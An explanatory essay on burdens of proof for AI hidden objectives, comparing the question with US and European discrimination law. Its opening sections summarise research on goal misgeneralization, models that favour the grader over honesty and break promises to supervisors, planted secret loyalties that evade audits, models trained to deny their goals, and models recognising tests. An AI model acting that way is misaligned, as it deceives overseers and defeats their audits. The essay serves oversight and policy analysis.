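# Who should bear the burden of showing an AI system has no hidden objective

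## What a hidden objective is and what a burden of proof does

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes an AI system's behaviour and that the system does not disclose. Someone may have planted it deliberately, or it may have arisen in training without anyone intending it. A burden of proof determines which party in a dispute must produce evidence, and which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The question of who should bear it arises when a government, a customer or a rival suspects that a model has a hidden objective and the developer denies it. No current test can rule out such an objective, so whoever bears the burden starts at a disadvantage, and the choice of who bears it can settle the dispute before anyone has examined the model.

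### How a model comes to have a goal nobody stated

A modern model acquires its goals through training, rather than having developers program them in directly. The model produces outputs, a person or an automated grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Because the score depends only on the outputs, two versions of a model that work quite differently inside can earn the same score throughout training and then behave differently when circumstances change.

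*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a simple case from a video game experiment. An agent, a program that chooses actions, earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to go to the end of the level. During training, doing so also got it the coin, but afterwards it did not.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives another example, which shows how a wrong goal differs from an ordinary error. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and in training a second bot always visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, still skilfully avoiding obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties. It had kept its skills and was using them for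 the wrong goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, its skills failed, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The paper attributes a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, without assuming any inner desire. By that definition, a chatbot has an objective if it gets dates wrong whenever the truth would embarrass one particular company, whereas a chatbot that simply gets a date wrong has made an error.

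Language models can pick up such goals as well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for models that aim at the grader's approval instead of at what the developer wants. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These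 versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the results do not describe a product on sale. They do show that a preference for satisfying the grader grew during training, although nobody had designed the training to produce it.

A hidden objective can also be planted deliberately. A secret loyalty is one that somebody puts into a model to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built one into small, freely downloadable models. They used about 60,000 invented conversations to train the models to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. They also trained the models to refuse when another politician's name was substituted. The loyalty appeared in about 70%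 of the conversations meant to trigger it and in almost no others.

Observers often cannot tell a planted goal from an accidental one. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended, a result of what the model had learned about its own origins. The behaviour fits that account but would also fit a deliberate instruction. Whether a model favours somebody is therefore a separate question of proof from whether its developer meant it to.

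An openly stated restriction belongs in neither category, even if it is foolish or unfair. If a developer publishes a rule that its model will not give certain advice, or even that it will favour the developer's own products, customers can read the rule and regulators can object to it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with a loyalty documented in a model's published specification, whereas a secret one is designed to escape them.

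### Why denials and good conduct do not settle it

Asking the model, the obvious first step, can reveal little about whether it has a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a test model to do whatever it had learned that automated graders score highly, including flaws. By default the model readily admitted this. To make the case harder, the researchers also trained it never to do so, and the admissions became rare. Training can thus teach a model to deny a goal separately from teaching it the goal. Lamerton and Roger's models likewise revealed nothing under direct questioning unless the questioner already knew which politician to ask about.

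Watching the model behave is better, but it can miss a hidden objective even when testers watch for longer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the developer's intention behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Most tests are situations of this kind. A loyalty with a narrow trigger also stays hidden unless the tester happens on the trigger.

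A model may also recognise a test and treat it as one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of safety tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When questioned after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it remarked unprompted on being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to mark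 its answers with a section sign whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and checked whether tools that read a model's internal activity could predict the sign. None of the tools did so reliably, even though the researchers consider this an easy setting.

This does not prove that models misbehave once the tests are over. Li and colleagues measured an ability, not a tendency to act on it, and some studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found that removing a model's remarks about being tested changed its answers little. Good behavior during tests is still evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, and nobody can yet say how much weaker.

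### The vocabulary of proof

Lawyers have terms for arguing under this sort of uncertainty, which a dispute over a carpet can illustrate. Suppose a woman leaves a carpet in good condition at a warehouse and gets it back torn. She says the staff were careless, and the warehouse denies it.

The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point or else lose that point. If the woman has this burden and offers no evidence, the case ends. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the judge or jury. If the woman has this burden and the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

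The woman was not in the warehouse and cannot say who dragged the carpet across a nail. In *Cumins v. Wood* (1867), which also involved carpets, the Illinois court addressed this problem with a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that a court draws from a given fact unless the other side disproves it. An owner who showed that goods went in sound and came out damaged, or did not come out at all, had made a *prima facie case*, a first showing strong enough that the other side must answer it. The court would then presume carelessness, because the keeper knew which people could get at the goods, and a careful keeper would have little trouble proving that care. Evidence about a fire perhaps answered the presumption for the rest of the goods, but the keeper offered no explanation for the carpets. Other courts have refused to presume carelessness from damage alone, so the Illinois rule was a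 choice that logic did not require.

Jurisdictions also choose how much of the burden a presumption shifts. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* shifts only the burden of production. The warehouse must bring some evidence, such as a handling log and a witness, but the woman still has to convince the court. North Dakota's rule is stronger. As the North Dakota Courts explain, it makes the party facing the presumption prove that the presumed fact is false. If the log and the witness leave the evidence evenly balanced, the warehouse wins under the federal rule and loses under North Dakota's. Much of the argument over AI developers depends on this difference, since it is easy to confuse "the developer must answer" with "the developer must prove it".

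### Reasons for placing the burden

Usually, whoever alleges something should prove it. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, an article in the state bar's journal, gives the conventional reason that a plaintiff disturbs the existing order by suing. That reason is weak when the existing order is itself in dispute, as it is when a developer has just released a model to millions of people.

Access to the evidence is a better one. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden as a way of keeping down the cost of finding things out. In their model both sides know what the evidence shows, and the party with the burden presents it only if it helps. The cheapest rule puts the burden on the plaintiff when

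(probability that the allegation is true) × (plaintiff's cost of showing it) < (probability that it is false) × (defendant's cost of showing that).

Suppose tracing the carpet's handling would cost its owner $400 and the warehouse $50, and half of all such damage comes from carelessness. Making the owner prove carelessness then costs $200 on average, and making the warehouse prove care costs $25, so the warehouse should bear the burden. If only one case in ten involves carelessness, the averages become $40 and $45, and the owner should bear it. The second consideration is therefore rarity, because making people prove the unusual thing saves effort.

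For AI, the two considerations support opposite answers. The developer holds the weights, the training data and the records of who changed what, which is a strong argument for making the developer present evidence first. Hidden objectives that matter may be rare, which is an argument for making the accuser go first, but nobody has a reliable figure for how rare. Hay and Spier's model also assumes evidence that settles the question. If the defendant holds such evidence, its silence is strong evidence against it, since a party with a videotape that cleared it would play the tape. But a developer may be silent because it has no test that can clear its model, even if the model has no hidden objective.

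Proving a negative is also difficult. The warehouse cannot show that no employee was ever careless, and courts do not expect it to. It can show that it had locks and kept a log, and that the fire was not its fault. Similarly, a developer cannot run its model on every possible prompt, but it can show what data went into training and who had access to the process. A careful developer could meet a burden to show those facts, but for now nobody could prove that a model has no hidden objective at all.

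### The error-cost threshold

The remaining consideration is which mistake does more harm. *Burden of Proof* (2012), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes the strictness of a proof burden as determining how errors are split between wrongly imposing liability and wrongly failing to impose it. A rule for AI systems follows from this in a short derivation.

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that a system has a hidden objective. Let C_w be the cost of wrongly blocking a clean system and C_m the cost of missing a bad one and releasing it. Blocking goes wrong only if the system is clean, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w. Releasing goes wrong only if the system is bad, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Blocking is the cheaper course when

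p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_w,

and solving for p gives

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A regulator should then block a system even when it is almost certainly clean, and the developer in effect carries the burden of persuasion, because it must bring the probability of a hidden objective down to 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the same rule for criminal trials, where the threshold is 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

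Some legal theorists reject any threshold below one half. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that a judge should never convict a defendant who is more likely innocent, because a false conviction inflicts undeserved punishment and a false acquittal inflicts none. His account deliberately leaves out the prevention of future harm, so it does not apply to a decision to hold a model back, but it does apply to a public finding that a company planted a secret loyalty, which looks much like a conviction. The same evidence may therefore justify delaying a release but fall far short of justifying accusing the company.

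The formula also shows that a weak test may not change the decision. Suppose that regulators start from a 2% chance of a hidden objective, and that a test passes every model without one and 90% of the models with one. A pass lowers the chance to about 1.8%. Regulators with a 1% threshold would still block the model, and regulators with a 50% threshold would still release it. To bring the chance under 1%, the test would have to catch slightly more than half of the models with a hidden objective. These numbers are invented, and real ones for p and C_m are mostly guesses, but the formula can show which guess a given policy depends on. It ignores the benefits of correct decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes about the version for criminal cases, and it assumes that a model is either fully released or not released at all.

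Courts and regulators have had to make such guesses before, about people's motives and about machines they could not inspect. American employment discrimination law comes first because its courts have long inferred employers' motives from indirect evidence and have set the order in which each side must make its case. Disparate impact law looks at results instead of motive, which suits a system whose intentions are obscure or absent. Diesel emissions provide an example of software that behaved differently under test. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude involves an AI developer and led to two rulings on intent. The audit experiments come next, since the fairness of a burden depends on whether any evidence can meet it, followed by the proposals and laws that already require developers to prove safety. The record of useful products that proof requirements delayed or stopped bears on C_w, the half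 of the formula that safety arguments tend not to estimate.

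## Proving an employer's motive in discrimination cases

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject, dismiss or otherwise disadvantage people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A worker who claims *disparate treatment*, meaning that the employer treated her differently because of such a trait, has to prove the employer's motive. (Another doctrine, disparate impact, covers rules that burden one group more than another, whatever the motive.) Employers rarely write down a discriminatory motive, and the statute does not explain how to prove one without an admission, so the courts created a three-step order of proof.

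### The three steps

Green, a Black mechanic, worked for McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis, from 1956 until the company laid him off in 1964 during general staff cuts. Green blamed racism and protested. He and other civil rights activists planned a "stall-in", in which drivers would block five roads into the plant during the morning rush. Green stopped his car on one of the roads and later pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. The following summer, protesters chained shut the door of a building where the company had offices, though Green's part in this was unclear. Three weeks later the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down because of the two protests.

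The order of proof comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The worker goes first and must show four things:

1. He belongs to a racial minority.
2. He applied for a job that the employer was trying to fill, and was qualified for it.
3. The employer rejected him.
4. The job stayed open, and the employer went on looking for people with his qualifications.

Green easily established all four facts, since the company itself called his past work satisfactory. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations for a rejection, which are that the applicant could not do the job or that no job was available. None of them shows a racial motive, but once they are established, courts presume discrimination unless the employer offers another explanation.

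At the second step, the employer must state a legitimate reason. McDonnell Douglas cited the stall-in, and the justices found this sufficient because Title VII does not require a company to rehire someone who deliberately broke the law to disrupt its operations.

The worker then gets a chance to prove that the stated reason is a *pretext*. Nobody disputed that the stall-in had happened, so Green had to show that it was not why the company rejected him. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that the most useful evidence would be evidence that white employees had done something comparably serious to the company and kept their jobs or got them back. Green could also point to how the company had treated him before, how it had reacted to his lawful protests, and its hiring statistics. The justices sent the case back for a new trial on these points, and Green lost.

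### How little the employer must prove

The employer had to "articulate" a reason, and appeals courts disagreed about whether that meant proving it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, required proof in Burdine's case. Burdine worked for a Texas state agency, in a federally funded job-training programme that the federal government was threatening to close. The agency agreed to reorganise the programme's staff. Its director fired Burdine and two others, kept a man as the only professional in the division, and testified that the three had not worked well together. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the agency had to prove, by the greater weight of the evidence, that it had legitimate reasons, and had to prove with objective evidence that the man was better qualified than Burdine.

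Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), rejected both requirements. The employer only has to produce enough evidence of a lawful reason to leave a real dispute about why it acted, and need not convince the judge that this was the true reason. The worker bears the burden of persuasion throughout. This is the weaker kind of presumption, which lets the warehouse in the carpet case win when the evidence is evenly balanced. It still has some force, because an employer that offers no reason loses once the judge accepts the worker's first showing.

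The Fifth Circuit had feared that employers would invent respectable reasons. Powell thought the rules already guarded against this. The employer must put a clear and fairly specific reason into evidence, and a lawyer's assertion does not count. It also has an incentive to support the reason, since the judge may not believe it otherwise. The worker can use *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and can also see the file of the federal agency that investigated her complaint.

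How well this works depends a good deal on the reason the employer gives. An outsider can hardly check whether three colleagues got on badly, but a claim that the worker misused the company credit card in August is much easier to test, because she can ask who else misused one and what happened to them.

### When the judge does not believe the reason

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until new managers arrived in January 1984. By June they had suspended, reprimanded, demoted and fired him, citing rule violations and a threat he had made to his supervisor. The trial judge did not believe these were the real reasons. The judge found that Hicks was the only supervisor punished for his subordinates' violations, that colleagues had got away with worse violations, and that his supervisor had provoked the quarrel to get him to make a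 threat. But the judge still ruled against Hicks, because he had proved that there was a crusade to get rid of him but not that its motive was racial rather than personal.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge who disbelieves an employer's explanation may still find no discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that Title VII punishes employers for discriminating, not for giving an explanation the court disbelieves. He added that disbelief does not show that the company lied, since a company usually has to rely on an employee's account of his own state of mind.

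Hicks's lawyers objected that an employer who gave a false reason would now do better than one who gave none. Scalia accepted this but replied that procedure often works that way, since a defendant who falsely denies a claim avoids the automatic defeat that a silent one suffers. The four dissenters worried that workers would have to disprove every innocent motive a judge might find in the record, including motives the employer had never mentioned. Something close to that happened to Hicks. The judge thought personal dislike might explain his dismissal, though his managers had justified it by his conduct.

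After the ruling, a jury's disbelief of the employer's explanation can still help prove discrimination. Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor at a plumbing products company, was fired, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He showed the jury that he had kept them properly and that the manager behind the dismissal had made hostile remarks about his age. The jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it saw too little evidence that age was the reason. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the jury's power to infer discrimination from a false explanation. An employee's first showing, together with good grounds for rejecting the employer's explanation, may be enough, partly because the employer is best placed to give the real reason. If it gives a false one, a jury may conclude that it is hiding something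 unlawful. The jury does not have to, and in some cases the rest of the evidence will make that inference unreasonable.

A dispute over an AI model could stall at the same point. A developer might give a false explanation of why its model favours a certain company, either to hide a secret loyalty or to hide that it carelessly trained the model on that company's advertising. Proof that the explanation is false does not by itself show which of these the developer was hiding.

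### The European rule

European Union law puts the burden of proof roughly where the Fifth Circuit had put it. Under Article 8 of Directive 2000/43, on racial and ethnic discrimination, a person must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. This rule does not apply in criminal cases. Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 has the same structure. If the facts would allow a tribunal to find discrimination without any other explanation, the tribunal must find it unless the employer shows that it did not discriminate.

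But British workers face a somewhat harder first stage. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that a difference in race or sex plus a difference in treatment is not enough to shift the burden. The worker must also show something that points towards discrimination. The four facts that Green showed might therefore not have shifted the burden in a British court.

A hypothetical dismissal shows where the two systems differ. A freight company has to cut one of its two dispatcher posts. Amara, who is Black, has worked there for nine years, and Tom, who is white, for three. Their manager dismisses Amara and testifies that she did worse in an assessment interview, but he has thrown away the score sheets. Two colleagues remember him saying, a month before the dismissal, that customers would feel more at home with Tom. The manager replies that he meant Tom's easy manner, and a third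 colleague confirms that Amara could be short with customers. The judge hears all of them and cannot decide whether the interview or Amara's race explains the dismissal.

In an American court, Amara has made her initial showing, but the company has answered it with evidence. That removes the presumption of discrimination, so she has to persuade the judge that race was the reason. She has not done so, and she loses. On the same evidence, she wins in a British tribunal. Her longer service, the missing score sheets and the manager's remark are together enough to shift the burden to the company, which has to prove that race played no part in the decision and has not done so.

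With small changes to the story, both systems would reach the same result. The company wins in both if the score sheets survive and show a wide, fairly marked gap, and Amara wins in both if the manager refuses to explain himself. The reversed burden matters only when the evidence doesn't settle the question, which happens quite often when one party was in charge of keeping it. Hicks's case is another example. Under the European rule, the halfway house would have had to prove that the crusade against him was personal, and it would have lost because the judge was uncertain.

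As a result, some innocent employers lose because they kept poor records. In terms of the error-cost formula, the European legislators accepted more wrongful findings against employers in exchange for fewer missed cases of discrimination. They also gave employers a reason to keep the score sheets.

### The attack on the American framework

Justice Clarence Thomas, the most prominent critic of the framework that creates a presumption of discrimination, argues that it is too hard on workers.

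His argument begins with when courts use the framework. The justices designed its three steps in 1973 for trials in which a judge decided the facts, and workers had no right to a jury under Title VII until 1991. Courts now apply the steps mostly at *summary judgment*, when a judge can end a case before trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. To survive that stage, a worker should only need evidence on which a reasonable jury could find for her. But the framework is worded in terms of *proving* a first showing and *proving* pretext, and some judges take the words literally.

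One example is the case of Ronald Hittle, a Christian who was the fire chief of Stockton, California. His supervisor told him to attend a leadership training programme, and he chose a religious one. An investigator hired by the city then listed his attendance, on city time and in a city vehicle, among his most serious acts of misconduct, and the city fired him. The city's lawyers, the Renne Public Law Group, say it fired him because of incompatible management styles and an inability or unwillingness to carry out its policies. The lower courts dismissed the case because Hittle had not shown that these reasons were a pretext, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Justice Thomas (2025) dissented in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Thomas thought that Hittle very likely had enough evidence for a trial, and that the framework had led the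 courts to overlook it. He also listed a dozen opinions in which lower-court judges had called the framework confusing or criticised it more harshly.

Three months later Thomas took his criticism further in a case about the framework's first step. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for the state of Ohio, had lost a promotion to a lesbian woman and then her own job to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her claim because they required members of a majority group to show, on top of the usual facts, "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. Writing for a unanimous Court in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson (2025) rejected that extra requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms. She assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies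 at summary judgment.

In a separate opinion in *Ames*, Justice Thomas argued that the framework has no basis in the text of Title VII and that its third step contradicts the text. The statute makes it unlawful for race to be *a* motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also played a part. The third step, as the Court has described it, requires the worker to prove that the employer's stated reasons were not its true ones. Suppose Amara really did score lower, and the manager dismissed her partly for that and partly because she is Black. The company has broken the law, but its stated reason is genuine, so a court looking only for pretext would miss the violation. The Supreme Court has told judges not to use the framework in such mixed cases, but Thomas argued that the statute gives them no basis for separating mixed cases from others.

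So far the Court has not taken up his invitation. In December 2025, it declined to hear a case in which a former fast food manager had raised questions about pretext under the framework, Mealey's reports. On 12 January 2026 it declined to hear *Licinio v. New York*, in which a demoted university employee asked it to overrule *McDonnell Douglas*. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes the framework, describes the employee's evidence as suspicious timing, a clean record and an admission by a university representative. The justices did not ask New York to respond, according to Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*, and this time nobody dissented, according to Employment Law Worldview. Declining to hear a case sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices approve of the framework.

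The lower courts are diverging. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, allows a worker to reach trial with any "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. Employment Law Worldview reports that in December 2025 the court revived a deputy sheriff's claim because the trial judge had looked only for pretext. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company*, decided on 3 August 2026, a worker asked the Fifth Circuit to abandon the *McDonnell Douglas* framework. The three-judge panel refused because the circuit's precedents bound it. But two of the judges, James Ho and Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod, added an opinion calling *McDonnell Douglas* wrong "in more ways than one", largely for Thomas's reasons, and offering to reconsider the precedents in a suitable case.

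### What can be said for it

Most of these complaints concern how judges have applied the third step, and they are much weaker against the first two. Jackson describes the framework as just an orderly way of evaluating evidence, with a first step that most workers can easily satisfy. Even Thomas accepts that a worker can prove a claim by satisfying the three steps, and objects to judges who treat this as the only way. NELA, an employees' lawyers' group that supported Ames, asked the Court to rule out overly rigid uses of the framework at summary judgment.

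The presumption also helps workers in a way that the ordinary rule on summary judgment would not. Under that rule alone, an employer could decline to explain itself and point out that the worker has no evidence of its motive. The presumption requires the employer, once the worker has shown a few mundane facts, to commit to a particular reason on the record before it knows everything the worker will find. One purpose Powell gave for this second step was to narrow the dispute to something the worker can attack.

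A reform could keep that duty but stop requiring the worker to disprove the employer's answer, which is roughly the Eleventh Circuit's approach. Congress could also write the framework into law, limit it or abolish it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). Courts have applied the framework beyond Title VII, to disputes over age, disability, housing and contracts, so any change would reach well beyond the workplace cases for which the justices designed it.

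### Getting the evidence to test a reason

Brandon Holloway, the worker in the Fifth Circuit case, would probably have lost under any of these rules. Procter & Gamble had given a reason that a worker could test. Its documents showed that he had charged about $215 of petrol and dinner to a company credit card, which he admitted, and that he had twice bypassed its purchasing department. Holloway said that colleagues of another race would have been treated more leniently. To show this, he needed the records of employees who had done similar things, but he offered only his own testimony, which he said was based on how he and other people felt. The Fifth Circuit observed that he had "conducted no discovery on this point".

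Green had tried to get such evidence, but the trial judge denied him statistical material that might have supported his claim of racial discrimination, according to a footnote in the 1973 ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court wanted him to have a fair opportunity to prove pretext. It thought that statistics obtained through reasonable discovery might help him, although they could not settle why the company had rejected him in particular. When Powell defended the light burden in *Burdine*, he likewise assumed that the worker could get access to the employer's files.

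Workers in much of Europe have far weaker rights to demand documents from employers, and the reversed burden of proof partly makes up for this. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, so an employer that withholds this information runs some risk of losing the case.

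Neither arrangement exists yet for someone who suspects that an AI model has a hidden objective. A user who notices that a chatbot keeps steering people towards one company's products can make a first showing from saved conversations. The developer can answer in a sentence, much as xAI did when it said that Grok's tendency to consult Musk's views was an unintended result of training. An investigator could check a reason that specific against the training data, the instructions given to the model and the record of who changed them, but the developer holds all three. If it can withhold them without penalty, its answer meets its burden of production and the user cannot take the case further.

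## Disparate impact and the search for a less discriminatory algorithm

Hicks lost because he could not prove why his managers had turned against him. Since 1971 American law has also allowed claims of *disparate impact*, which challenge a neutral rule for its unequal effects, whatever the motive behind it. Much of the legal writing on biased algorithms starts from this doctrine because intent is hard to apply to algorithms, as Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) observe in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

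### From motives to results

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required applicants for its more desirable jobs to have a high school education or pass a standardised intelligence test. The requirements kept out Black workers far more often than white ones, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them. An employer could keep a requirement that disproportionately excluded Black applicants only if business necessity justified it.

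The lower courts had been generous to Duke Power. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, recounts that the company introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect and kept segregated facilities until the workers filed a complaint. *Griggs* can therefore mean that an unjustified disparity is unlawful in itself, or that it is unlawful because it is good evidence of a motive that nobody can prove directly. For decades courts mostly followed the first reading, but the Justice Department now insists on the second.

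Congress has since written the doctrine into Title VII, and a case now has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Lawyers call this a *less discriminatory alternative*.

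The burdens shift in an order similar to that in *McDonnell Douglas*, but here the employer has to prove its justification, not merely produce evidence of one. Even a sincere and sensible justification fails if the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative that would also meet its needs.

### Who had to prove necessity

It took twenty years to settle who carried the burden at the business-necessity stage, and nobody has fully settled who must deal with alternatives.

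At first employers carried both burdens. A few months after *Griggs*, the federal appeals court for Virginia and the Carolinas held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that a practice was not necessary if an acceptable alternative would serve the business equally well with less racial impact. The employer therefore had to show that no such alternative existed. Three other appeals courts had adopted the same rule by 1974.

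In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court still required the employer to prove that its test was related to the job. It added that if an employer did so, the workers could then try to show that another test would work as well without the same racial effect. This remark did not affect the outcome, because the company had already lost, but it became the standard order of proof. The justices did not say whether *Lorillard* was wrong. They also called an available alternative evidence of pretext. Black and colleagues consider this a confusion, because a pretext hides a motive and a claim about effects does not depend on one.

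The Supreme Court reduced the employer's burden in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Mostly nonwhite workers at an Alaskan cannery complained that the company's other jobs went mainly to white people. The Court held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the workers bore the burden of persuasion throughout. It also required workers to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The Court feared that employers who had to defend every statistical imbalance would hire by quota to protect themselves.

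Congress reversed the first of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made the employer prove business necessity, but it kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice. Congress could not agree on how to define an alternative practice, so the Act refers courts to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove*. That law was unclear because the Supreme Court had hardly discussed alternative practices.

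The Act gives the worker the burden of showing an alternative, but some courts have continued to ask employers about alternatives. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company forbade its delivery drivers to have beards. The rule excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court held that the company had to prove it had no effective alternative, and the company failed because it could easily have made a medical exception. There was a similar disagreement in housing law until 2013, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) put the burden of showing an alternative on the person suing, so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

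### The doctrine under attack

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the theory.

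Departments that give out federal money have been removing disparate impact from their civil rights regulations. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, followed by the Transportation Department in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In January, HUD (2026) proposed to repeal its 2013 housing rules, which would leave the whole standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Repeal would remove the written rule on who must prove what, but people could still bring these claims because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. Credit has a separate federal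 rule, also from 2026.

The most ambitious attack came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional. Its argument starts from a 2009 Supreme Court ruling that New Haven had racially discriminated by throwing out the results of a fire department promotion exam. The city had done so because white firefighters scored better and it feared a disparate impact suit. The Office concludes that liability for effects pushes employers to make decisions by race, and that the government may not push others to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do. To keep the statute constitutional, the Office would impose liability only where a disparity points strongly to intentional discrimination.

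That reading would move most of the burden back to the worker. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements would count as job-related unless they were arbitrary, and the employer would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful. The worker would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, taking its cost into account.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, two law professors, replied that the Office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). History supports them on at least one point. Congress passed the 1991 Act partly to make employers prove necessity, and presuming that their tests are job-related relieves them of much of that burden. But the Supreme Court may disagree. In *Louisiana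 v. Callais* (2026), on which the Office relies heavily, the Court read section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, another statute about discriminatory results, as requiring a strong inference of intent.

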